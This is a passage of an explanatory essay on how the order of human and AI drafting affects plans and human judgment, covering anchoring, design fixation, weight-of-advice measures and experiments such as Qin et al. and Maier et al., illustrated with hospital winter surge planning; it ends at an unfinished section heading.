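# Who leads when people and AI write plans together, and what it does to human judgment

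## What it means to lead when a person and an AI write a plan together

People now write plans, proposals, diagnoses and software designs with AI systems, mostly large language models, which produce text in response to written requests. A model can return a full draft in seconds, so anyone who works with one must decide, deliberately or by habit, whether to form their own view before or after reading its draft. Research on that choice draws on the psychology of judgment, design studies and software engineering, and much of it predates these AI systems.

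Suppose a hospital team has to write a plan for a winter surge in patients. NHS England's *Winter planning 2026/27* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts, local health boards and councils, called for such plans, with drafts due by the end of August, stress tests in September and sign-off by 30 September. The Government of Alberta's *Health system ready for respiratory virus season* (2026) describes options such a team might consider, including new triage teams and 194 temporary hospital spaces that managers can open if demand rises. It also credits home care and similar schemes with freeing the equivalent of 175 acute beds.

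The team could ask an AI assistant for a complete surge plan and edit what comes back. It could write its own plan and have the assistant look for gaps and tighten the wording. Or it could tell the assistant to only ask questions, such as how many extra beds the team can staff, who decides when to open them, and where patients will go if they are fit to leave but have no care at home.

| Part of the work | AI drafts, team edits | Team drafts, AI improves | AI only asks questions |
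|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Team, often in one line; the AI fills in the rest | Team | Team, prompted by the questions |
| Listing options | Mostly the AI | Team; the AI may add some | Team, on the topics the AI raises |
| Writing the first draft | AI | Team | Team |
| Revising | Team | AI proposes, team accepts or rejects | Team |
| Deciding | Hospital board | Hospital board | Hospital board |

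Leading means setting a plan's goal, options or first draft. Typing or approving the text does not count as leading, but revising it sometimes does. A team takes the lead back if it deletes half the AI's draft and reconsiders the plan's purpose, but not if it only corrects figures such as the number of beds.

Writing the first draft is a way of leading because a draft, though only a proposal, changes the job of everyone who reads it. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), a study of people designing health apps with generative AI, notes that once an interface is visible, an open design problem becomes the narrower task of responding to it. The study also warns that unless researchers account for the model's contribution, they may take the finished design as plain evidence of what the user wanted, and the same risk applies to plans.

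### The last word and the list of options

The board has the final say in every column of the table, whoever led. For winter 2025/26, NHS England's *winter preparedness annex board assurance statements* (2025) gave each board statements to confirm with a yes or no, and an optional space for comments. A board can answer no, but it has only one plan to consider and cannot weigh options the planners never listed.

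Some of the leading happens before the local team meets, because whoever writes the templates and targets sets part of the goal. In this year's letter, NHS England told planners to use the sign-off templates early to shape their plans, rather than as a checklist afterwards. It also set targets, such as no ambulance waiting more than 45 minutes to hand over a patient.

All of this can happen without an AI. *Winter planning starts in people's homes, not hospital corridors* (Thompson, 2026) reports the view of England's directors of adult social services that focusing only on hospital capacity misses chances to keep people well at home. The complaint is arguable as a description of national policy, since the July letter asks for virtual wards, home-based care and joint planning with councils. But it is hard to fault as a description of how a frame works, because a team that edits a draft about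 beds will probably spend its meeting discussing beds.

In AI-first work, the person sees the AI's draft or advice before forming a view, while in human-first work the person records a view or a draft before seeing the AI's. The question-only assistant does not fit neatly into either category. The team sees no draft, but an assistant that asks four questions about beds and none about home care has partly set the options.

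Writing research supports keeping these parts separate. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers on AI writing tools and interviewed 15 writers. They used Flower and Hayes's 1981 model of writing, in which planning includes setting goals and generating and organising ideas, and turning ideas into prose is a different process. Academics and other writers concerned mainly with content wanted to keep ownership of the planning, while creative writers cared more about control of the wording and revision. Ownership, the feeling that a text, idea or plan is one's own, is worth measuring but is poor evidence of who led. A team may well feel that a plan is its own after a few hours of editing one that somebody else wrote.

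### Drivers and navigators

Programmers have argued for a quarter of a century about a similar division of labour in pair programming, where two people write software at one computer. *All I Really Need to Know About Pair Programming* (Williams and Kessler, 2000) describes one partner who drives, controlling the keyboard or writing down the design, while the other continuously reviews the work and thinks about where it is heading. Williams, in *Pair Programming*, calls the second partner the navigator, who watches for tactical and strategic defects. Williams and Kessler advised partners to take turns driving, even when one was far more experienced, so that the observer would stay engaged.

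Leadership here means a role assignment, made in advance, that determines which partner plans, drafts, reviews, revises or decides. People may not keep to these roles. For *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt observed professional pairs on two teams at California start-ups for about forty hours over four months. Apart from the typing, they found no consistent division of labour. Partners of equal skill moved between strategy and detail together, and when one partner knew more about the task, that partner dominated. Even so, holding the keyboard had a subtle but consistent effect on the pair's decisions.

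The study covered only two teams, and the pairs were writing code with each other, without an AI. Still, it gives reason to doubt that calling the human the "navigator" puts the human in charge of direction. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023) reviewed early work on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Some researchers had described Copilot as the driver and the human as the navigator, but programmers kept having to take over as driver. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a related distinction between planning decisions and execution decisions. When an AI drafts a whole surge plan, the AI is the driver for nearly all of the first draft, and the roles don't switch unless the team deliberately switches them.

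### Why the order might matter

Anchoring occurs when a value or draft people have already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. In the standard demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the value they have and adjust it too little.

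People can also produce the starting value themselves. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently anchored on their own first few steps. A human-first team therefore has an anchor too, but it made that anchor itself, so its errors at least do not start out as the AI's.

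Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea of anchoring to planning. A plan succeeds only if every step does, and people who anchor on the odds of a single step overestimate the odds of the whole plan. If a plan has seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan has only about a 48% chance of working. Each step of a surge plan can look sound even when the plan is more likely to fail than not, whoever drafted it.

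The wheel is an imperfect model of an AI draft because its number had nothing to do with the question, whereas a draft may contain good information that is sensible to move towards. *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (Yocco, 2026) gives an invented example of a user who would have priced something at $120, sees an AI suggest $150 and settles on $140. If $150 is right, the anchor helped. Researchers measure this movement as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. A high weight is a fault only when the advice is bad or when the person's task was to check it. Yocco's column, which is a practitioner's argument and not an experiment, adds tasks that call for a wide search of alternatives. A high weight would therefore be a fault in surge planning, which calls for such a search,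 and in the board's review, which is a check.

A single estimate can be anchored, but a plan also depends on which ideas come to mind. Fixation means staying close to an example one has seen and so producing less varied ideas. Jansson and Smith named the design version in 1991, after asking engineering students to design a bicycle rack, a measuring cup for the blind and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students first saw a sample design. Smith recounts in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that both groups produced the same number of designs, but those who had seen the sample copied its features far more often, including its faults. The sample measuring cup lacked a necessary overflow device, and students who had seen it tended to leave the device out. The sample coffee cup had a leaky straw and a mouthpiece, and students drew these even though the experimenters had pointed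 out the faults and forbidden them. Professional engineers also showed fixation.

Because the counts were equal, anyone measuring this effect needs to compare the options as well as count them. A team can list ten options that are all versions of one. Smith's explanation is that recalling an idea makes it easier to recall again, and the ideas that come most easily crowd out the rest. For groups, he suggested alternating between solitary and shared work, which somewhat resembles the human-first order.

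Findings about fixation in product design may not apply fully to hospital surge plans. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, point out that most fixation studies cover the early generation of ideas, usually for physical products. They also object to treating fixation as harmful by definition and propose defining it instead as a restricted exploration of possible designs that arises from an unconscious bias. A hospital team knows its wards better than a student knows measuring cups, and that knowledge might protect the team from fixation or cause it. AI material does not always narrow the search. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites one design experiment in which generative AI reduced fixation and another in which it increased it.

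### Four outcomes that need different studies

People arguing about AI-first work often fail to distinguish four possible harms: a worse plan, a narrower set of options, less independent judgment and a lasting loss of skill. Any of them can occur without the others.

It is unusually hard to establish that one surge plan serves its purpose less well than another. Safavi, Prestipino and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Modeling in Emergency Preparedness for COVID-19*, note that few hospitals had fully tested their surge plans before the pandemic, and that nobody knows the timing or size of a surge in advance. NHS England credits early planning and collaboration for last winter's emergency and ambulance results, the best in three years, but no one could rerun that winter without them to see what difference they made. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns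 teams to different orders of work. They can then have judges score the plans without knowing which order produced each one, or run every plan through the same simulated surge.

Quality scores do not show whether the range of options has narrowed, and they may even rise as it does. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests. When entrants could see the leading submissions, average quality rose and originality fell substantially. Both changes reversed when they could not. The relevant measure is often collective diversity, which is how much results differ across many people working on the same task. If forty hospitals each get a slightly better plan from one model and all forty plans neglect home care, no board looking at its own plan will notice the shared omission. Only a study that collects many plans for the same task can detect it.

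Independence matters most for oversight, in which people check AI work and have the power to change or stop it. A judgment is independent if it is formed without seeing the AI's answer, so that its errors do not come from that answer. Suppose the AI's draft contains a serious fault one time in ten, and a reviewer working independently misses such a fault one time in five. A serious fault then remains in 2% of plans. If the reviewer simply follows the draft, it remains in 10%, and the board still sees two parties in agreement. Tversky and Kahneman described the general problem that overlapping sources of evidence make people more confident while making their predictions less accurate. Even a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer may make the same errors, because both may have learned from the same flawed guidance.

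Approval records alone cannot show whether reviewers have lost independence, because a reviewer who agrees with a good draft looks the same as one who agrees with everything. Researchers have to have the AI go first for some people and second for others, and include cases in which the AI is wrong. They can then count overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when one's own judgment or a check would have been better. Yocco recommends a small version of this order comparison to product designers, and suggests asking experienced users why they stay close to the AI's recommendation. Users who say it's usually right are giving a reason, but an answer that they weren't sure they had grounds to change it is closer to a symptom of lost independence.

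A lasting loss of skill shows only when people work without the AI. A team might write an excellent plan with the AI this October and be no worse at planning next year, or it might find that nobody remembers how to build a demand forecast. Ma and colleagues treat learning as a separate outcome from quality, productivity and satisfaction because a pair can do well on a task while one partner learns little from it. An experiment that ends when the plan is finished cannot measure a lasting loss. Researchers need to test people later without AI and compare them with a group that worked unaided, ideally with scores for both groups from before the AI arrived.

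## How an earlier draft can change a later judgment

An experiment can show that people who saw an AI's draft first ended up close to it without showing why. They may have adjusted too little from the draft, failed to think of alternatives, wanted to save effort, or believed with good reason that the AI knew better. A remedy that works for one of these causes may not work for another.

### Four reasons for staying close to a draft

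Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as too little adjustment from a starting figure. A planner who reads that a surge will need 100 extra beds lowers that figure, but not as far as their own knowledge supports.

Smith attributes fixation to blocked recall, which affects ideas more than numbers. For example, reading a draft about triage teams and temporary beds could keep someone from thinking of home care.

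An earlier draft can also change a later judgment by saving effort. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, an economist's analysis of AI in scholarly writing, points out that doing nothing used to leave a writer with a blank page and now leaves a plausible manuscript. The draft becomes the default and stands unless someone makes the effort to replace it. Stopping early can be reasonable, because a good draft that took no effort makes further search less worthwhile. But Fourie predicts that people will stop earlier than they would endorse on reflection, because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Suppose another attempt takes an hour and brings a benefit worth an hour and a quarter of effort. A patient planner makes the attempt, while one who discounts later benefits by 30% values the benefit at about 53 minutes and sends the existing draft.

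Replacing a draft can also carry a personal risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who must release or jail a defendant. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the judge should release anyone with less than a 50% chance of offending or failing to appear. If an algorithm recommends jail, and a release that goes wrong is twice as bad for the judge because they overruled it, the threshold falls to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after taking the recommendation into account would then jail someone they would otherwise have released. A hospital manager who departs from an AI's surge plan may face similar blame.

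Deference can be rational, since people should give more weight to a source that is more often right. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants saw photographs and AI recommendations and judged the chance that each person was over 21. They put about 0.03 more weight on the AI for every extra 10 percentage points of accuracy they believed it had, and about 0.03 less for every extra 10 points of confidence in their own view. Both effects are small but in the direction that rational deference predicts.

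| Reason for staying close | If people know the advice is worthless | If people record their own view first | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | Pull remains | Pull weakens, because they start from their own figure | Irrelevant numbers shift estimates; more time reduces the shift |
| Blocked recall | Pull remains | Ideas already written down survive | Just as many ideas, but less varied and with copied faults |
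| Saved effort or fear of blame | Pull weakens, unless departing from the draft is costly | Pull weakens, because an alternative already exists | People change more when changes are easy and safe |
| Rational deference | Pull disappears | No difference, because they end up with the same information | Weight follows the AI's known accuracy |

Researchers can use the third column to separate deference from the rest. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, had students estimate the dates of 100 historical events, such as the fall of the Roman Empire. Some saw another student's estimate before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Everyone then judged how likely the other student was to be close to the truth. By that point both groups had the same information, so pure deference would have made them equally confident in the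 other student's estimate, but those who had seen it before giving their own were more confident in it.

In a later experiment, Koehler and Beauregard asked students for their own estimates separately from their final answers, and these supposedly independent estimates had also moved towards the advice. The students were apparently treating estimates that the advice had already shaped as independent support for it. This is a reason for caution when a reviewer reads an AI's plan and says they would have written much the same, although the experiment involved dates rather than plans, and the advisers were students rather than AI systems.

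### Measuring the pull

The formula for the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A planner who first estimates 60 beds, sees an AI recommend 100 and settles on 80 has given the advice a weight of (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the planner kept the first estimate, and 1 means the planner fully adopted the recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving about half of the way is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate.

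The formula requires a recorded first estimate because the final answer alone doesn't show how much the advice changed it. A planner who ends at 95 beds after the AI recommended 100 may have started at 60 and moved most of the way to the AI's number, or started at 94 and moved by only one. Researchers therefore usually record people's judgments before and after showing them the advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs.

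Researchers studying AI-first work can't record a person's unaided estimate first without turning the task into human-first work. Getting that estimate afterwards doesn't work either. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) notes that it would be impractical to ask a clinician to forget what an AI had shown her and judge the case afresh. Rosbach and colleagues instead collected pathologists' unaided estimates two weeks before showing them the same tissue images with AI predictions. The predictions then counted for almost as much as the earlier estimates in the pathologists' new answers. However, people may answer differently two weeks later even without an AI. Researchers can also randomly assign people to see the AI's answer or not, which measures the AI's average effect but doesn't show whose answers it changed.

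The ratio is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It falls below 0 when people move away from the advice and rises above 1 when they move past it. Many researchers clip such values, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect. One alternative uses only absolute distances and always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction of the change. Someone who starts at 50, hears 60 and moves to 40 scores 0.33, despite having moved away from the advice.

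### What anchoring does to accuracy and to error detection

Suppose a planner and an AI each forecast how many extra beds a hospital will need. Their errors are independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 beds for the planner and 8 for the AI. The average of the two forecasts has a typical error of √(10² + 8²) / 2, or about 6.4 beds, which is smaller than either forecast's own.

If the planner instead sees the AI's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, anyone who averages this anchored forecast with the AI's gives the AI 75% of the weight while believing they have given it 50%. The error is √(2.5² + 6²), or 6.5 beds. Accuracy hardly changes because both averages are close to the best possible mix, which gives the AI about 61% of the weight and has an error of 6.2 beds.

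The order matters much more when the AI fails. Suppose its forecast is wrong by a further 30 beds, perhaps because someone gave it the wrong admissions data. The hospital raises an alarm whenever the two forecasts differ by more than 20 beds. The average gap between independent forecasts is 30 beds, so the alarm usually sounds. Anchoring halves every gap, which brings the average down to 15, below the alarm's threshold.

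| | Independent planner | Anchored planner | Anchored planner, threshold halved to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average when the AI is sound | 6.4 beds | 6.5 beds | 6.5 beds |
| Error of the average when the AI is wrong by a further 30 | 16 beds | 23 beds | 23 beds |
| Alarm sounds when the AI is wrong by a further 30 | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| Alarm sounds when the AI is sound | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |

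A hospital that checked only the accuracy of its forecasts in ordinary winters would see no reason to care which came first.

As the last column suggests, if anchoring halves every gap, halving the threshold restores detection completely, with no more false alarms than before. This works only if the hospital knows how strong the effect is and the effect is the same for everyone, every time.

The estimated weight of advice depends on the method. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.38 for one AI when averaged person by person, and 0.65 when all the forecasts are fitted together. The pooled method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. A hospital would set its threshold at about 12 beds if it relied on the lower figure and at 7 if it relied on the higher one.

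People also differ in how much they follow AI advice. In the pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the average weight on the AI's advice was 0.41, but 77 participants did not change their answers at all and the others averaged 0.51. An average can be a poor guide to any one reviewer. If half of a hospital's planners ignored the AI and half copied it, the average weight would still be 0.5, but the copiers would never trigger the alarm at any threshold, and a threshold of 10 beds would detect the 30-bed fault only about 47% of the time.

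The pull also varies with circumstances. It was stronger under time pressure for the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues, and *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded more to advice when it came rarely. The pull may also depend on the size of the disagreement, which is what the alarm measures. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments on this relationship and disputes the earlier view that people simply give advice less weight the further it is from their first opinion.

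### Whether following good advice is a bias

Much of this may seem unfair to people who follow an AI because it is usually right. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes that objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues. In the study, online workers saw recommendations from a simple statistical model and predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match that figure. In the test, the researchers reversed eight of the model's 36 recommendations, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed recommendations more often than workers who had less time, which the researchers interpreted as reduced anchoring.

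Collins replies that the workers had every reason to trust the model. He sees its recommendation less as an anchor than as a prior, a starting belief that people revise as evidence comes in. Disagreement with the AI also can't show whether people were adjusting from its answer or deferring unless they saw a clear reason not to. In a second experiment, people working alone did better than those with AI help when the AI was wrong, but markedly worse when it was right. To avoid doing worse when the AI was wrong, the assisted workers would have had to ignore it altogether.

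Collins thinks the usual problem is instead that people move too little towards good advice. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, except on creative tasks.

The objection is sound if the goal is accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right 65% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right in about 75% of cases. A reviewer who wants the most correct answers should defer to the AI whenever they disagree, and doing so isn't biased.

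That reviewer, however, catches none of the AI's errors. If the reviewer reports every disagreement, the reports cover 65% of the AI's errors. About three in four reports are false alarms, so someone has to investigate them, but without the reports the board learns nothing from the review beyond the AI's own answer. Collins's argument therefore fails where the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. A reviewer can reasonably believe that the AI is probably right and still owe the board a record of the disagreement. The objection also does not undermine Koehler and Beauregard's result, because deference cannot explain why the order of the same information changed people's confidence.

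### When to consult the AI

The case for judging first is weaker when the person and the AI make the same mistakes. If flawed guidance raises both bed forecasts by 30, the gap between them does not widen, and the alarm sounds only at its background rate of 12%. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) note in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* that sources whose errors depend on one another tend to agree more but are usually less accurate.

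*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of this overlap. An informative recommendation can't harm a perfectly rational user, who can always ignore it, but it can harm someone who counts shared evidence twice, such as a doctor who adds a test result to an AI's diagnosis that already includes it. With little overlap, the AI helps even this imperfect user. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the best policy is to withhold the AI until it improves. With high overlap, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The model leaves out any value, beyond better decisions, in having a person check the AI.

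*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to compare ordinary AI advice with a procedure that kept human and AI judgments separate. If a person and the AI agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. This procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer, and decided against the wrong answer only 47% of the time. By comparison, people who received wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer kept that answer 80% of the time.

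This seems to contradict the findings from the bed forecasts, where independence did little for accuracy but greatly improved detection. Part of the explanation is that Berger and colleagues did not compare AI-first with human-first work. In at least two of the datasets, the people receiving advice had already given their own answers. The procedure also settled disagreements by vote, whereas an alarm would lead to an investigation. The results are still evidence against assuming that a second opinion will catch an error just because the person giving it hasn't seen the AI's answer.

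Other models vary when the AI gives advice. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm withhold uncertain recommendations, so that people can use their own knowledge without the burden of overruling it. Lehner and Yeo simulate several arrangements for cancer screening, in which clinics face a heavy penalty if a review finds that a doctor would have caught a cancer without the AI. In one of their illustrations, the AI more than doubles the value of screening decisions, yet the clinic would be better off without it. In the simulation most favourable to both patients and clinics, doctors judge every case first and consult the AI only when unsure. That result assumes a smaller penalty for blame and ignores the extra work. The arrangement also provides incomplete oversight, because a doctor who is confidently wrong never consults the AI.

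Another approach is to show people the evidence without a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to place houses in one of three price bands, with help from a simple statistical classifier that was wrong on half of the houses. When the classifier was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer 74% of the time if they saw its recommendation, and 53% if they saw only the evidence for and against each band. However, seeing only the evidence led them to reject correct answers more often, 24% of the time rather than 18%. The evidence could still mislead them. On one house where it favoured the wrong band, everyone who saw only the evidence chose that band.

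### Plans carry a frame and a list of options

The number in the bed example gives the reader one anchor, but a plan also defines the problem and lists options. A reviewer who cuts the AI's figure from 100 beds to 60 strongly disagrees with the number but may still have accepted, without noticing, that the problem is a shortage of beds. The weight-of-advice formula cannot measure this influence because there is no numerical distance between options such as opening a ward and expanding home care.

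Fourie gives the example of a historian with a document that the familiar explanation of events can't account for. If she asks a language model for a draft before stating the problem herself, it will probably return the familiar explanation. Asking for more drafts may not help. If she unknowingly favours versions that resemble the first, she will rank all the later ones by the same preference, and a larger set gives her more chances to choose a familiar but weaker account. Fourie says this is a hypothesis, and that no available experiment has isolated such a preference in how people evaluate drafts.

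Omitted options are even harder to detect. If the AI's plan leaves out home care, a reviewer who only edits that plan has nothing to compare it with, while a reviewer who listed the options beforehand can check the plan against the list. Fourie recommends that authors first record their question, main claim, evidence, causal reasoning and doubts in rough form. He presents this as a rule of thumb that takes time and suits experienced people better than beginners. For a surge team, the equivalent would be a page stating the goal, the options and what could go wrong, because writing down only a bed count would give the team an independent view of only that number.

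## Experiments on who writes first

Fourie advises people to write down their own question and reasons before asking an AI for a draft. This advice is easy to test, and several experiments come close to doing so. Some randomly assign people to begin with or without the AI, while others let people begin alone and vary what the AI does next. People who begin a text themselves tend to feel more ownership of it. The effects on quality and on the range of ideas are less consistent and seem to depend at least as much on the AI's role as on who began.

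Researchers usually express these effects as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Three ideas before the AI

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to save three ideas of their own before they could open it.

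| Average result | AI from the start | AI after three own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Working time | 9 min 35 s | 11 min 51 s |

The differences in similarity (d = 0.75), autonomy and ownership are fairly large. The difference in the number of ideas is less certain, because a gap that size would appear about 6% of the time even if the order made no difference. The groups did not differ reliably in the variety of ideas within each person's list.

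The three required ideas probably explain part of the result for similarity. If people in the human-first group kept all three, then they wrote more than half of an average list of 5.6 ideas before seeing anything from the AI. Their lists would look less like the AI's even if they relied on it just as heavily afterward. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly keep the ideas they write in advance, which matters for independence, but it doesn't show that writing them makes people more resistant to what they read next.

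The requirement that everyone submit at least three ideas may also have affected the count. People who had the AI from the start could reach three with its help and stop. People in the human-first group already had three when they got access to the AI, and its ready-made prompts each asked for four more. They then added about 2.6 ideas on average, fewer than the 3.9 that the other group wrote in total.

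The human-first group also worked 24% longer. At its own pace, the AI-first group would have reached about 4.8 ideas in the same time, closing roughly half the gap. But thinking first takes some of that extra time, so it would be wrong to subtract all of it. The experiment had no third group that used the AI from the start and then had to add three ideas of its own. Such a group would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the extra work.

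Qin and colleagues propose that starting alone increases people's sense of autonomy, which increases their sense of ownership, then their confidence, and finally the number of ideas they produce. However, they measured all three feelings after the task, so people may equally have felt confident because they had just written a long list. The researchers didn't score the ideas for quality, and they told participants not to worry about whether their arguments were factual. A surge plan needs facts, and people writing one also have to choose what to claim, whereas these participants were given a claim.

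### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

A team that writes first still has to decide what to ask of the AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) tested that choice with 486 adults in the United Kingdom, who had to find new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Participants worked with the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

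Four people from the innovation department of a car manufacturer rated each idea's originality and usefulness. The researchers measured diversity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, calculating how far each idea lay from the average of the others in its group. Participants rated how much ownership they felt and how much mental effort they used.

| Group | What the AI did | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (0–100) |
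|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gave a fact and an analogy, asked for new versions, then asked about details | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | Listed three alternatives, then three ways to develop the idea | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewrite | Turned a short idea into a finished one | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | Answered whatever the person typed | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
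| No AI | Nothing | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

People in the question, suggestion and rewrite groups all wrote an idea of their own before the AI joined in, yet the rewrite group produced the least diverse ideas of the five groups. The researchers had limited the first idea in that group to ten words so that the AI would do most of the creative work. Writing first did not keep ideas diverse when people wrote so little. A surge team that types one line about its goal and asks for a full plan is in much the same position.

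Compared with no AI, rewriting raised quality by d = 0.55 and questions raised it by d = 0.36. The suggestion group and the ordinary chatbot group did not do reliably better than people working alone.

Questions may have led to slightly lower quality than rewriting. Maier and colleagues tested each AI group's quality only against the group without AI, but the published averages for questions and rewriting differ by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With groups of about 100, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from a slight advantage for questions to a disadvantage of 0.36 points. The difference in effort is much clearer. People who answered questions found the task about as demanding as people who had no AI, whereas the rewrite group found it much easier. A busy team might reasonably decide not to use an assistant that saves it no effort.

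The question group scored well above the rewrite group on ownership (d = 0.57). The researchers say questions preserve ownership, which slightly overstates the result, because people without an AI scored 0.4 points higher than the question group.

The diversity scores also need careful interpretation, because a set of winter surge plans can vary widely simply because some are off topic. The ordinary chatbot group scored as high as the question group, but the researchers suspect this was partly because some of its participants strayed from the task. Across the whole experiment, ideas that differed more from the rest tended to get lower quality ratings.

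The researchers also compared each person's first idea with their final one. Ideas in the question group moved 0.07 further from the group's starting average, while ideas in the rewrite group moved 0.09 closer to it. Some of the rewrite group's change may come from the word limit. Its ten-word ideas began much further apart than the question group's ideas, at about 0.50 against 0.37, and the software may score fragments as less alike than full sentences.

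In a sample of 20 conversations from each AI group, 90% of people in the rewrite group accepted the AI's version without developing it. Most people sampled from the suggestion group added nothing, or only details the AI had already offered. Everyone sampled from the question group added something of substance. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that such cameras work in low light and infrared, the participant changed the idea to detecting threats and protecting people.

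The AI in that example also did more than ask questions, since its fact about infrared pointed towards the new idea. In the hospital case, an assistant that mentioned virtual wards and then asked how they might change the plan would likewise have supplied an option itself. The question group received facts, analogies, questions and a fixed series of steps together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

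### The same test with a product

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people, who had to invent a product for British university students that would sell for less than £40. This task is somewhat closer to planning, since people must identify a need and a group of users and work within a price limit. Students rated the ideas. Every group now had the same 15-word limit for the first idea, which removed one weakness of the first experiment. The researchers also added a group in which the AI rewrote ideas in stages and people chose between its versions.

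Questions and one-step rewriting now raised quality by almost the same amount compared with no AI (d = 0.49 and 0.50). Rewriting in stages raised it by 0.39. Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot again made no reliable difference. Together, the two experiments suggest that quality is as high or nearly as high when the AI asks questions as when it writes, at least for ideas of a few sentences.

The result for diversity held up only in part. Questions again led to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting (d = 0.39), but they had no reliable advantage over rewriting in stages and led to clearly less variety than the ordinary chatbot (d = −0.48). Suggestions, which had looked weak in the first experiment, beat one-step rewriting by more than a standard deviation. The researchers' explanation is that inventing a product made people look for real needs, so they treated the suggestions as inspiration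 rather than just adopting them. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. It remains unclear whether suggestions in surge planning would work as they did with car parts or as they did with student products.

Ownership was higher with questions than with rewriting, whether the rewriting was done in stages or in one step. One difference was d = 0.49 and the other was d = 1.33. The larger difference is listed for rewriting in stages in the main analysis but for one-step rewriting in a supplementary analysis, so it's unclear which lowered ownership more.

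The students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas from one-step rewriting scored 2.24 out of 7, slightly below the 2.34 for ideas from people who had no AI, even though the rewritten ideas received much better quality ratings. Ideas from the questions condition scored 2.51. The comparison was exploratory and the differences are small, but they are a reason not to rely only on ratings of originality and usefulness to judge whether an idea would succeed.

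### Ownership follows the words more than the direction

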